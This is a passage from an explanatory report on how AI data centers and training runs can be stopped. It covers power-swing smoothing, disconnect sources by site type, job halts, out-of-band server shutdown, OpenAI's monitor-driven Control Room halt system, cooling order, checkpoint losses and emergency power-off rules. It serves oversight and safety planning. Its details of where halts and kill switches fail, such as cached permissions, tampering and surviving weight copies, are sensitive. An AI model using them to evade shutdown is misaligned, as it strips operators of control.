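Generators cannot follow these changes. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, so a single turbine would need at least 84 seconds to follow the 28 MW drop in the example. Meanwhile, the turbine produces more power than the servers use, and its shaft speeds up. On a large grid, thousands of spinning machines share the disturbance, but an off-grid campus has only its own machines to absorb it. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand at Colossus 1 jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Oscillations like these twist the shafts of turbines and generators back and forth and wear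 them out. xAI responded by installing its first 150 MW of Megapacks.

According to Occam Edge, in a configuration modeled by Vertiv, which makes UPS equipment, the load on the generators could change by only about 1 percent per second. If the load changed faster, the generators' protection would treat the change as a fault and disconnect the load.

Suppose the invented campus had its own power plant and trained one large model. If its 80 MW of server demand fell by 80 percent, the total would drop from 100 MW to 36 MW. At 1 MW per second, the generators would need 64 seconds to come down, and a battery would have to absorb the shrinking surplus:

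½ × 64 MW × 64 s = 2,048 MJ ≈ 0.57 MWh.

That is less than a tenth of the energy in the campus's UPS batteries. However, the battery has to accept 64 MW almost instantly and repeatedly. The largest dips in a power trace that *EasyRider* uses for testing come about every 22 seconds, or nearly 4,000 times a day.

### How operators smooth the swings

Operators can fill the dips in power draw with software. On Meta's 150 MW cluster, Ardestani and colleagues run meaningless calculations whenever the GPUs would otherwise be idle. The program can make each GPU draw nearly 800 watts, slows training by less than 3 percent and completely removes the power pulses that training causes. It also wastes electricity, and would draw about 66 MW if it ran on all 83,000 GPUs at once. A steady reading on the site's power meter therefore does not prove that the GPUs are doing useful work.

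Capacitors, which store a small charge and release it quickly, handle the shortest swings. The capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 racks cover changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. Nvidia reports that rack storage and power controls cut one rack's peak demand by up to 30 percent in a test. *EasyRider* adds a battery at the rack, which spreads an 80 percent drop in power over 30 seconds or more. The prototype was rated at only 10 kW, less than a tenth of the load of a modern AI rack.

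Sources differ on whether a UPS can smooth the power swings of an AI load. According to *EasyRider*, conventional UPS systems are not designed to smooth swings that last for seconds. Vertiv's lab data suggest that battery size matters most. An undersized battery bank smoothed an AI load only briefly before draining, while a bank with twice as many cabinets continued to smooth it. A UPS battery sized for one short outage a year probably isn't suited to thousands of small cycles a day.

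Large batteries at the power plant or substation can smooth the whole site's power demand. Tesla reports that its Megapack controls cut rapid variation by more than 70 percent in selected tests. But the swings still pass through the site's own cables and switchgear on their way to the batteries, which is the main argument for putting storage in the racks. Some off-grid sites instead use heavy spinning machines, which can keep producing voltage for a while as they coast down. Fuel cells must be paired with large capacitors. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, would need about 1.6 GW of capacitors.

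Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen people in the power and data center industries for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. Several described cranks that had broken off small gas engines. The Uptime Institute and others said that operators sometimes had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks. One unnamed person said that turbines at Colossus in Memphis had developed cracks, and SpaceX did not respond to Malik's questions. Andrew Cunningham, who runs the hydrogen supplier GeoPura, described cracked turbines at much smaller UK data centers.

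These accounts fit the known mechanism, and Holbrook and colleagues' report of shaft wear at Colossus 1 makes the claim about cracks there more plausible. But Malik cites no inspection records or failure rates, and some of the people interviewed sell equipment that smooths power. Power swings are probably damaging some machines, though it is unknown how common the damage is.

### Batteries in the racks and high-voltage DC

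All this storage makes a site harder to turn off, and storage in the racks adds the most places to disconnect. Suppose the invented campus used racks of 140 kW, roughly the figure at Fairwater. Its 80 MW of servers would fill about 570 racks. If each rack had a battery that could run it for one minute, each battery would hold

140 kW × (1 ÷ 60) h ≈ 2.3 kWh,

and all of them together about 1.3 MWh. That is only a fifth of the energy in the central UPS batteries. But a central UPS with 2 MW modules has forty batteries to disconnect, assuming one per module, and the racks have 570. They are also spread through the server hall, beyond the reach of the room's breakers.

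A command to the servers might not disconnect these batteries. In the *EasyRider* design, sensors detect a change in the rack's current and the battery responds automatically. This fast response does not depend on the software that manages the battery's charge over longer periods. To be sure the batteries are disconnected, a person would probably have to open a physical switch at each rack or row.

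In newer designs that use high-voltage DC, equipment outside the computer rack does the first conversion from AC, often in a separate cabinet called a power sidecar. Metal bars then carry 400 V or 800 V DC to one rack or a whole row. Batteries and capacitors can connect to the same bars. If ten batteries share a bar, disconnecting nine leaves it live, and the capacitors still have to discharge after the tenth is disconnected.

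The higher voltage also makes mistakes more dangerous. A 48 V bar can cause severe burns if a tool shorts it, but 800 V can easily kill by electric shock. DC is also harder to interrupt. Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc between its opening contacts. Direct current does not, so these circuits need switches built to break DC under load.

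### What to cut at each type of site

The table lists the sources someone would have to disconnect at each type of site, but not the order, which depends on the wiring. A site can change type. Colossus 1 began off-grid and now has utility feeds, and Vantage intends to shut down VA2's turbines once the site has a grid connection. Developers of many other campuses plan to keep their turbines as backup after connecting to the grid, which would add utility feeds to the list without removing anything.

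| Site type | Everyday supply | Sources to cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary data center (the invented campus) | Grid | All utility feeds; backup generators; UPS batteries |
| Grid-reliant AI hall (Fairwater Atlanta) | Grid | All utility feeds; batteries that smooth power swings; any generators or UPS for cooling, network and storage |
| Grid-parallel campus (Colossus 1) | Grid and on-site generation | All utility feeds; every turbine, engine, fuel cell or solar array; large batteries; any backup generators and UPS batteries |
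| Export-only campus | On-site generation | Every turbine, engine or fuel cell; the grid connection, which is still live; large batteries; any backup generators and UPS batteries |
| Off-grid campus (VA2, Colossus 2) | On-site generation | Every turbine, engine or fuel cell; backup and black-start generators; large batteries; any UPS batteries |
| Any of these with in-rack batteries or high-voltage DC | As above | Everything listed for that type, plus each rack or row battery and the capacitors on the DC bars |

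## Stopping the servers by command, and what an abrupt cut costs

An administrator can stop the computing without disconnecting any of these sources. They can halt one program, shut down a server's operating system, turn the server off through a small controller on its circuit board, or switch off its outlets in the rack. All four methods are routine and far more selective than a breaker, because an administrator can stop one training run and leave the others running. But they all depend on software, a network and a valid login, and a server usually keeps running if one of those is missing.

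### Halting a job

On a large cluster, people submit their programs as jobs to a scheduler, which assigns each job to free machines. To stop a job, its owner or a cluster administrator sends a cancel command, and the scheduler signals every process in the job to exit. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, and Kubernetes, which many cloud companies use, both wait 30 seconds by default and then kill whatever is still running. A job spread over thousands of GPUs therefore usually stops within about a minute.

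Halting one job may hardly change the site's power draw, because on a busy cluster the scheduler soon gives the freed machines to the next job in the queue. Halting every job at once makes the draw fall steeply, so a campus that runs on its own turbines might have to stop its jobs in stages unless its batteries can absorb the whole drop.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a central system, built for the company's own research, that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The servers stay powered on, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can remain in the GPUs' memory.

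OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that covers every research workload in which a model generates output, including evaluations, data processing and the practice tasks that models attempt during training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not.

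The software caches recent permissions for a short time, so a halted job can keep generating for up to 35 seconds, until its cached permission expires. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when the monitor alerts OpenAI's responders, they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A decision that took the full half hour would last about fifty times as long as the halt.

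Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking a model offline in its public services. A check on requests for output would probably not stop pretraining, because the model learns from existing text without generating any. Staff would therefore have to cancel a pretraining run through the scheduler.

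A company that uses AI agents on someone else's servers has no scheduler to command, but it can cut off the agents' access to its own systems. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The model keeps running for everyone else.

### When the halt system is down

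If the central controller of Slurm or Kubernetes crashes, jobs already running continue. Both systems are designed this way so that a fault in the scheduler does not destroy days of work, but it means nobody can cancel a job in the normal way until the controller is back.

Control Room, by contrast, fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests for model output until Control Room is working again. Nobody can keep a job generating by disabling it, but a fault in it can interrupt all the research that depends on it. A company would probably accept such interruptions more readily for research than for a service with paying customers.

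In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a similar idea for hardware from Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Each data center chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that cutting the servers' network connection may be enough to stop a company's deployment of a model. Users can then no longer reach the model, but the servers keep computing. Cutting the connection can also block the halt command, so whoever unplugs the network may then have to reach the servers through a separate management network or walk to them.

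### Shutting down the operating system

Shutting down a server's operating system stops every program on it. An administrator logs in and gives the command, or uses a management tool to send it to thousands of servers at once. The operating system signals each program to exit, writes any data in memory to the drives, and then tells the hardware to turn off. This takes from a few seconds to several minutes. Most Linux servers allow each service up to 90 seconds to stop before killing it, and a storage system that doesn't respond can delay the shutdown for longer.

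If several people's jobs share a server, the administrator normally drains it first, which means the scheduler lets current jobs finish and assigns no new ones. Draining avoids lost work but can take days if a job is long.

The shutdown command needs an operating system that still responds, a network path to it and an account with administrator rights. In an outage, the account may not work if the company's login service runs on servers that are down. Careful operators keep a few emergency accounts that do not depend on that service.

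### Ordering a server off through its management controller

If the operating system has frozen, an administrator can still reach the server through its baseboard management controller, a small computer inside the server. The standards body DMTF defines the controller as typically an independent microprocessor. It runs on the server's standby power and often has its own port on a management network that carries no ordinary traffic, an arrangement engineers call out-of-band access. DMTF also publishes a common set of commands for these controllers, called Redfish, and it now covers most data center computing equipment.

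Redfish has two main commands for turning off a server. GracefulShutdown signals the operating system to shut down. Lenovo's *POST*, a manual page for the company's servers, explains that the command only triggers the operating system's power-button action, so the server may do something else or nothing, depending on its settings. OpenBMC's *State management and external interfaces*, a design document for open-source controller software, defines the other command, ForceOff, as "Turn off the unit immediately (non-graceful shutdown)." ForceOff does not involve the operating system, so programs get no warning and no chance to save.

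A reply from the controller does not prove that the server is off. Lenovo's documentation says that some of its servers signal success with the code 202, which in web protocols means that the machine has accepted a request but may not have finished it. Lenovo advises waiting 5 seconds and then checking the power state.

How quickly an administrator can shut down a whole campus depends on how many commands they can send at once. The hypothetical campus has 18 servers in each of its 570 racks, or about 10,000 in total. Shutting them down one at a time, with a 5-second wait for each, would take about 14 hours, whereas a script that handled 500 at a time would finish in under two minutes.

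Anyone with the controller's address and password can use these commands. In a colocation building, that is normally the tenant. The commands fail if the management network is down, the password is missing or the controller has frozen.

Facebook lost both network paths to its servers in October 2021, when a faulty command during maintenance disconnected its data centers from each other and from the internet while the out-of-band network was also down. The company had to send engineers to the buildings, where physical security slowed them further. The servers had power throughout. When the network is down, someone standing at a server can still hold down its power button, which usually forces it off after a few seconds.

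### Switching off the outlets

Many racks have a switched power strip with a relay behind each outlet. An authorized user can open the relay over the network, typically within a second or two. Unlike the other three commands, this also cuts off standby power, so the management controller loses power and cannot turn the server back on. For a server with two cords, the user has to open both relays. If the records of which server is plugged into which outlet are wrong, the user may turn off someone else's machine.

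The relays usually stay in their last position if the strip's controller fails or loses its network connection, so the outlets remain on. Staff then have to pull the cords or open the breaker that feeds the strip.

AI racks often have no outlets for individual servers because every server tray draws DC from a shared bar. Someone can turn off the rack's power supplies, by command if the equipment allows it, but this affects every tray in the rack and leaves any battery on the bar connected.

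| Command | Typical speed | Reach | Who can issue it | If the control path fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt a job | Up to about a minute; at most 35 seconds for model output at OpenAI | One job on any number of servers | Job owner, cluster administrator, sometimes a monitoring system | Jobs usually keep running; OpenAI's research models stop generating |
| Shut down the operating system | Seconds to minutes | Every program on the server | Server administrator | Server keeps running |
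| Force off through the controller | A few seconds | The server, except standby power | Anyone with the controller's credentials | Server keeps running until someone presses its button |
| Switch off the outlets | A second or two | Everything plugged into them | Whoever manages the power strip | Outlets usually stay on until someone pulls the cords |

### Why the load should stop before the cooling

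Chillers can usually stay off until the generators start, but the pumps in a liquid-cooled hall often have to keep running. In the usual design, pumps in coolant distribution units move coolant through cold plates, which are metal blocks mounted on the hottest chips. If all the pumps lose power, the chips slow down, shut themselves off or suffer damage. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that this takes only seconds with the most common kind of cold plate, in which the coolant stays liquid. It takes about 30 to 60 seconds if the coolant boils on the plate, and minutes if the servers sit in a tank of coolant.

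ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research proposals, cites measurements in which liquid-cooled servers at full load slowed down about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped flowing. It says air-cooled servers typically take 5 to 10 minutes to heat up. The liquid-cooled servers were rated at no more than 160 watts, however. In ASHRAE Journal Podcast's *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers*, the engineer David Quirk puts current chips at 1,000 to 1,500 watts each, so the servers in a modern AI rack would probably slow down sooner.

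The time depends on how much material the heat can spread into. Without cooling, the temperature initially rises at a rate equal to the power divided by the mass times its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works this out for a 25 kg computing unit that draws 5 kW:

5,000 W ÷ (25 kg × 500 J/kg·K) = 0.4 K per second.

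A margin of 25 degrees is gone in about a minute. That unit is for use in space, but the formula is the same on the ground. Now suppose that a 1,000-watt chip can heat only half a kilogram of copper in its cold plate. Copper has a specific heat of about 385 J/kg·K, so

1,000 W ÷ (0.5 kg × 385 J/kg·K) ≈ 5.2 K per second,

and the same margin lasts less than 5 seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* goes further and says that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling, and a time that short would probably require nearly all the heat to stay in the chip itself.

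Sources differ on whether the pumps have battery backup. *AI and cooling* (Rahkonen, 2025) says that coolant distribution units typically run on UPS power, while ASHRAE says that chillers, pumps and other cooling equipment usually have no UPS. This may be because newer AI halls differ from older ones. A crew therefore has to find out which switchboard feeds the pumps before opening a breaker.

The fans matter too, because cold plates do not collect all the heat. In Rahkonen's example of a 130 kW rack, the plates remove 70 percent, which leaves 39 kW for air cooling. By Quirk's figures, two to four typical cloud racks produce about that much heat.

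A safe order is to halt the jobs, turn off the servers, confirm that their power draw has fallen, and turn off the pumps and fans several minutes later. If the cooling has already failed, there may be no time for these steps. The orbital paper concludes that moving the work to other machines is too slow to protect the chips, and that the hardware must cut its own power within seconds.

### The work lost since the last checkpoint

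During an orderly stop, the training software can save a final checkpoint and lose almost no work. An abrupt power cut erases all progress since the last complete checkpoint. If the run saves every 30 minutes and the power is equally likely to fail at any moment, the loss is between 0 and 30 minutes of work, and 15 on average.

Suppose one training run uses the whole invented campus. With 72 GPUs in each of the 570 racks, it has about 41,000 GPUs, and the average loss is

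41,000 × 0.25 h ≈ 10,250 GPU-hours.

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $31,000 of computing, or twice that in the worst case. The lost work would also have used about 20 MWh of electricity. The cost is small for a run on this scale, and training software already has to handle such losses. Meta's Llama 3 run, for example, stopped unexpectedly about every three hours.

The loss is slightly larger if the checkpoint takes time to write. A checkpoint includes the weights and the extra numbers that the training method keeps for each weight, which together take about 14 bytes per weight in a common setup. A model with a trillion weights therefore has a 14-terabyte checkpoint, which takes 140 seconds to write at 100 gigabytes per second. If training continues during the write, a power cut before the write finishes forces the run back to the previous checkpoint. This raises the average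 loss to a little over 17 minutes.

The time needed to write a save also limits how quickly servers can stop in an orderly way. A scheduler that allows 30 seconds before killing a job would interrupt the final save, so the administrator has to save first or allow more time. If the grid fails, a UPS that lasts 5 minutes leaves enough time to save, provided it also powers the storage and the network. A GPU hall without a UPS has no time to save, and a hall whose UPS lasts 1 to 2 minutes can save only if the generators start.

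An abrupt cut to servers running inference stops every answer in progress and may leave an agent's task half done. Conversations already saved to a database remain.

### Damaged files and failed parts

An abrupt cut can leave a file half written. Good training software writes each new checkpoint separately and replaces the old one only once the new one is complete, because a cut during a direct overwrite could destroy the only usable copy. Databases write each change to a log first, then use the log after a restart to finish or undo whatever the cut interrupted.

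These protections fail if a drive signals that a write is complete while the data is still in its temporary memory. Most drives made for data centers have capacitors that hold enough energy to finish the write, but cheaper drives may not. Even when no data is lost, checking and repairing a large storage system can take hours.

Good figures for how much hardware fails after an abrupt power cut are hard to find. Old hard disks that have spun for years may not start again, power supplies can fail from the surge of current at startup, and solder joints can crack as parts cool and warm up. All of these can also happen after an orderly shutdown, so much of the risk comes from letting the equipment go cold and restarting it. The main extra danger of an abrupt cut is overheating, if the cut stops the cooling pumps while the chips are still running.

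### What survives a power cut

A power cut clears a server's working memory. The main memory and the fast memory beside a GPU store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away and needs refreshing many times a second. Without power, the contents normally fade within seconds, although cold chips can hold them longer. The running copy of the model is lost, along with any unsaved work.

The weights in storage survive a power cut because flash drives and hard disks keep their contents without power. The finished weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single drive. A company that offers a model to the public normally keeps copies at several sites, and the other sites can continue to run it when one loses power. Cutting the power to a campus stops the computing there, but anyone with the files and enough suitable hardware can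 start the model again.

This is why Vermeer describes a local cutoff as technically trivial but a global one as almost impossible. To stop every copy of a model, someone would first need to know where all of them are.

### Bringing the servers back

After a halt order, an administrator can often restart the job within minutes, because the servers are still on and cool. After a full power cut, staff must first restore the electrical supply and the cooling, then the network, the storage and the login services, and only then the servers that depend on them. This can fail if two systems depend on each other to start. For example, the password for a login service may be stored on a server that staff cannot log in to until that service is running.

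The servers also have to start in groups. Each power supply draws a brief surge of current as its capacitors charge, and thousands of simultaneous surges could trip breakers. At ten racks every 30 seconds, the invented campus would need about 28 minutes to start all 570. A sudden return of computing work is risky even when the power has stayed on. During Facebook's 2021 outage, power use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts, and the company's engineers warned that suddenly reversing the drop could endanger electrical systems. Some servers start by themselves when power returns, which is one reason crews lock the breakers open before working on equipment.

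Before training resumes, staff test the GPUs and network links, replace failed parts, and load the last checkpoint onto every machine. If this work took four hours, the 41,000 GPUs would lose 164,000 GPU-hours, sixteen times the average loss from not saving a checkpoint before the cut. Recovery can take much longer. The South Korean internet company Kakao needed more than five days to restore its services fully after a 2022 fire led to a power cut at its data center.

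## The emergency power-off button

Unlike all of these commands, an emergency power-off (EPO) button works without a computer. It is usually a large red push-button near the exit of a server room, and anyone who can reach it can cut the room's power without a login. Schneider Electric's *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015) defines an EPO as a control that powers down one piece of equipment, or an entire installation, from a single point. In data centers, an EPO usually cuts power to one room or part of a room, because the US electrical code requires no more than that.

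### What happens when someone presses it

The button belongs to a separate low-power circuit that operates much larger switches elsewhere, so the servers' current does not flow through it. In EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012), the electrical code instructor Mike Holt describes a common arrangement with a button at each main exit. Pressing any of them operates a contactor, which is a heavy-duty switch moved by an electromagnet, or trips one or more circuit breakers. For the button to trip a breaker, the breaker needs a shunt trip, a small coil that releases the breaker's latch when current flows through it.

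The breakers typically open in less than a tenth of a second, and the servers stop almost at once without saving anything. For servers with A and B cords, the button has to open the breakers on both sides.

Designers wire the button's circuit in one of two ways. In some systems, pressing the button sends current to the trip coils. A broken wire then disables the button, and staff may not find out until they need it. In other systems, a small current flows all the time and pressing the button interrupts it, so a broken wire shuts down the room. Riello UPS, a manufacturer, describes the constant-current design as typical for UPS equipment but warns that older units may use the other design.

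### Why the batteries have to be in the circuit

If the button cut only the supply to the UPS, the UPS would keep the servers running on its batteries, as it does in a grid failure. Nova Electric's *Emergency Power Off (EPO) Option for Galaxy Series UPS Systems* describes one solution, in which the same button also trips an extra breaker between the battery and the UPS.

The button's effect on a UPS varies even within one manufacturer's range. According to APC's *Symmetra PX 250/500*, pressing it trips that model's output and battery breakers and turns off the inverter and the bypass around it. APC says that only the battery breakers trip on the 100 kW model. The input stays live unless the owner adds a shunt trip to an upstream breaker. Riello UPS notes that some cheaper circuits stop only the inverter and leave the battery connected. The only reliable way to find out what a particular button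 does is to test it, which requires shutting down the room.

Batteries inside the computers are easier to miss. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes a server whose own battery keeps it running after the room loses power, unless an installer has cabled the room's button to the server's emergency panel. The in-rack batteries at AI campuses pose the same problem on a larger scale. If the button stopped the cooling but not the rack batteries, liquid-cooled chips at full load might overheat within seconds.

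### Why the ventilation stops

The button normally also stops the room's air conditioning and closes its dampers, the hinged plates that seal a duct where it passes through a fire-resistant wall. During a fire, running fans would spread smoke to other rooms and supply the flames with fresh air.

Fans could also blow away the gas many server rooms use to put out fires. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* quotes the 2013 edition of NFPA 75, a fire protection standard for computer equipment, which requires any air handler that would exhaust the gas to stop when the gas is released. Fans that only recirculate air within the protected room can often stay on. The standard also requires power to electronic equipment to be cut when the gas is released, unless a risk analysis shows a need for continuous power. A room can therefore lose power during a fire even if nobody presses the button.

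The US electrical code requires the disconnect to cover "all dedicated HVAC systems serving the room". It is less clear whether that includes the pumps that move liquid coolant through the racks, especially if they sit in another room and serve several halls. A crew that wants to leave the pumps on for a few minutes to remove the remaining heat would need to know how the designer interpreted the rule.

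### What stays live

The lights stay on because the code does not require the button to disconnect them. Voltage remains on the incoming side of every breaker that tripped, and in the switchgear and transformers upstream. Other server halls keep running. A UPS in a separate room may also stay on if the designer chose to have the button disconnect only the circuits from the UPS to the servers.

Whether the generators start depends on which breakers the button opens. If it opens only the breakers that feed the room, the utility feed is still live upstream and the generators stay off. If it opens a main breaker ahead of the transfer switch, they start. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* describes firefighters running into the same problem at sites without a button. They trip the main breaker, as they would in an ordinary building, but in a data center that may only start the generators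 or shift the load to the UPS batteries.

Generators covered by the US standard for emergency and standby power have their own stop control. EC&M's *Remote Manual Stop Stations in Emergency Power Supply Systems* quotes the requirement for a remote manual stop outside the room housing the engine. Some sites also connect the generators to the emergency button. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes a button that shuts down the UPS, batteries and generators together, well beyond what the electrical code requires for a server room.

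### The Pentagon fire of 1959

The button is usually traced to a fire at the Pentagon in 1959. The fire started in a computer room run by an Air Force statistical agency, which had no sprinklers in the room, and burned for more than five hours, fed by magnetic tape. According to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010), data center designer Richard Schlosser spent a week tracing the requirement back through old codes and concluded that it began with this fire. By his account, Congress asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to write rules for computer rooms, and these included a kill switch at the computer console.

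The dates fit, since NFPA published its first computer-room standard three years after the fire. But the link to the button depends heavily on Schlosser's research, and some details are uncertain. TechTarget has published damage figures of $30 million and just over $6 million for the same fire. In another account, IBM recommended the switch to NFPA to protect property, not lives. Both accounts could be true if the fire prompted the rules and IBM suggested what to put in them. The fire probably led to the first rules, but it is less certain that anyone at the time was thinking about firefighters with hoses, the main reason people give for the button today.

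### What the US code requires

Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which NFPA publishes and states and cities adopt into law, covers computer rooms. Designers who follow the article can use easier wiring methods but must provide a way to disconnect the power. It does not require every data center to have an emergency power-off button, though many people in the industry believe it does.

The easier wiring rules mostly apply to the space under a raised floor. Many older server rooms blow cold air through this space, and the code normally restricts cables there because burning insulation would release smoke into the airflow. Article 645 allows cheaper cable types and lets installers leave the computers' cables unfastened, which helps when staff move equipment every few months.

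NFPA (2024) contains the panel's revised text for the 2026 edition, the current one. Section 645.5 sets six conditions for using the article's wiring rules instead of the ordinary ones: the disconnect, separate or damper-protected ventilation, safety-certified equipment, access only for people who work on the computers, fire-resistant walls, and no unrelated electrical equipment in the room. A designer who wires the room by the ordinary rules can ignore the article and leave out the button.

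*Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, by a building official who posts as jar546, explains that the new edition moved these conditions from section 645.4 without changing the choice of whether to use the article. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC Changes* (2025) lists no changes to Article 645. jar546 also admits enforcing the button requirement for years and recalls that no designer ever objected that the project did not use the article, so some sites probably have buttons that the law never required.

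For rooms that do use the article, section 645.10 requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or a designated zone, and a similar way to stop the dedicated ventilation and close the dampers. NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 12 Meeting Output* (2024) requires staff to group and mark the two controls, and allows one control to do both jobs. Section 645.11 extends the disconnect to any UPS in the room and requires the disconnect to separate the battery from its load. It exempts certain industrial systems and power sources of up to 750 volt-amperes, such as a small battery inside a server. A battery that can run a 140 kW rack is nearly 200 times that limit, although a local inspector might have to decide whether it counts as a UPS.

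### The 2011 revision and the critical-site exemption

Until 2011, the controls had to be at the main exit doors. The 2008 wording, which Solar365 reproduces, also required that pushing a button in disconnect the power. Members of the data center association AFCOM and the Uptime Institute began lobbying for a change in 2007. The 2011 edition let owners agree with the local authority on another location. Schlosser gives the example of a locked room that firefighters can enter but the public cannot.

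The same revision let some sites do without the button altogether. The exemption applies to a "critical operations data system", which the code defines as one that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Almost any commercial data center could claim business continuity, so a lot depends on whether the local authority agrees. In the 2026 text, the site must meet all five of these conditions:

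1. It has an approved procedure for cutting the power and stopping air movement in the room or zone.
2. Qualified staff are available at all times to advise emergency crews and tell them how to disconnect the equipment.
3. The room has a fire detection system that senses smoke.
4. It has an approved fire suppression system of a suitable kind.
5. Cables under a raised floor are of the types the code allows there.

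An exempt site still needs a way to cut the power. It relies on a procedure and a person who knows how to carry it out, rather than a button that anyone can press, so the crew must be able to reach that person.

New data centers may rarely need the exemption, so a recently built AI hall may well have no button. Mission Critical's *The 2011 NEC Brings Change to IT Equipment* points out that a site with overhead cables or no raised floor probably has no use for Article 645. In *UPS Disconnect Switch*, an online discussion among electrical professionals, one participant writes that designers of new data centers have very rarely chosen the article in the past 10 to 15 years. That is one person's impression, but it fits the move to overhead cabling.

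### The British approach

BS 7671, the British wiring standard, calls for emergency switching wherever someone may need to cut the supply to remove an unexpected danger, regardless of the type of cable used. The designer has to judge whether a server room is such a place. A single action must cut the supply, and releasing the control must not turn the power back on. The Electricity at Work Regulations, which have legal force, also require a suitable means of cutting off the supply to equipment and isolating it where this is necessary to prevent danger.

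Countries also differ on whether the button may have a cover. EPI's *The computer room of a data center does not have an EPO* explains that TIA-942, a data center standard used in many countries, calls for a button only if the local authority requires one, and in that case also calls for a cover. Some countries prohibit full covers because lifting one takes time, and allow only a raised ring around the button.

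### Firefighters against operators

Firefighters want to spray water and use metal tools in a room without touching live equipment. They may never have seen the building, and they have no time to study its wiring diagrams. A labeled button by the door gives them a quick first step toward cutting the power. Schlosser recalled that fire officials saw the 2011 change as a big step backward for safety and found it hard to give up the switch at the door.

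Operators object to paying for two power paths and then having to install one button that turns off both. Ken Brill, who founded the Uptime Institute, called an accidental press "a corporate heart attack". Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that IT managers dread the buttons as single points of failure, and that some local authorities have granted exemptions because an outage would be so costly.

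Holt answers that a room needing a fire crew is about to lose its computers anyway. This argument is convincing for a large fire but less so for a smoldering power supply in one rack, which staff might isolate while the rest of the room keeps running. If the servers handle emergency calls or hospital records, turning them off can itself put lives at risk.

The button also protects people less than it appears to. A crew that relies on it alone could still encounter live lighting circuits, rack batteries or the incoming side of a distribution unit. A knowledgeable person on site is better protection, provided someone is there at all hours. The case for a button is strongest at sites with few staff, where nobody could otherwise make the room safer quickly.

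### When someone presses it by mistake

People have mistaken the button for a door release, and boxes stacked by an entrance have pressed it. Trinity Information Services, a healthcare computing company in Michigan, lost power to a new data center after an accidental press on Easter Sunday 2003, as it was bringing clinical applications online. The local fire authority then let the company bypass the buttons so that they would work only if staff enabled them. But the building's plans contained a mistake, and a loop of wiring went around the bypass. Another unwanted activation cut the power in 2008. TechTarget reports no duration or cost for either outage.

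In January 2005, another customer pressed the button at the Seattle data center that housed the blogging service LiveJournal. The service was down for about a day, far longer than it took to restore the power, because staff had to check more than 100 servers and repair databases.

In the best-known case with a published cost, a contractor deliberately broke the glass over an emergency power-off button and pressed it. This happened in April 2007 at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's power grid. Twenty technicians took about seven hours to restore the computers, at a cost of $14,000. That is about $100 per technician-hour, so the figure probably covers only the repair work. The state's power stayed on, but the operator temporarily lost access to the electricity market.

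Costs at an AI campus could be much higher. Suppose the invented campus's 570 racks are in 20 halls of 4 MW, each hall has its own button, and one training run uses every rack. Pressing one button turns off only a twentieth of the servers but stops the whole run, because the GPUs work in step. The run loses the work done since the last checkpoint, and a four-hour recovery would also leave all 41,000 GPUs idle, at a cost of about $490,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The run might resume sooner if the software can leave out the hall without power.

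APC notes that several of its smaller UPS models do not record an emergency power-off in their event log, so investigators may have only a camera recording or a witness's account as evidence that someone pressed the button.

### Covers, locks and zones

The simplest safeguard is a hinged clear cover, preferably with an alarm that sounds when someone lifts it, and a label that nobody could confuse with a door sign. Holt mentions breakaway locks, which withstand an accidental bump but open with a firm pull. EPI recommends pointing a camera at the button. None of these would have stopped the contractor in California, who broke through a glass cover.

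A two-step control, which might require pressing two buttons at once or holding one down for several seconds, makes an accident even less likely. But a firefighter in smoke and thick gloves also has to work out the steps, and in Britain a control that needs two actions might not satisfy the single-action rule. Bypass switches let staff test the button or work near it without risking an outage, but as Trinity found, a bypass is reliable only if the drawings it is based on are accurate. If someone forgets to remove the bypass, the button won't work.

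Zones limit how much one press can turn off. They help most in a colocation building, where a mistake in one tenant's room doesn't have to affect the others, and much less when the building runs a single large training run. More zones mean more buttons, and a fire crew has to find the right one. Under the 2008 wording, each zone also needed its own way to contain fire and smoke, which made small zones expensive.

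### Using the button to turn off a campus

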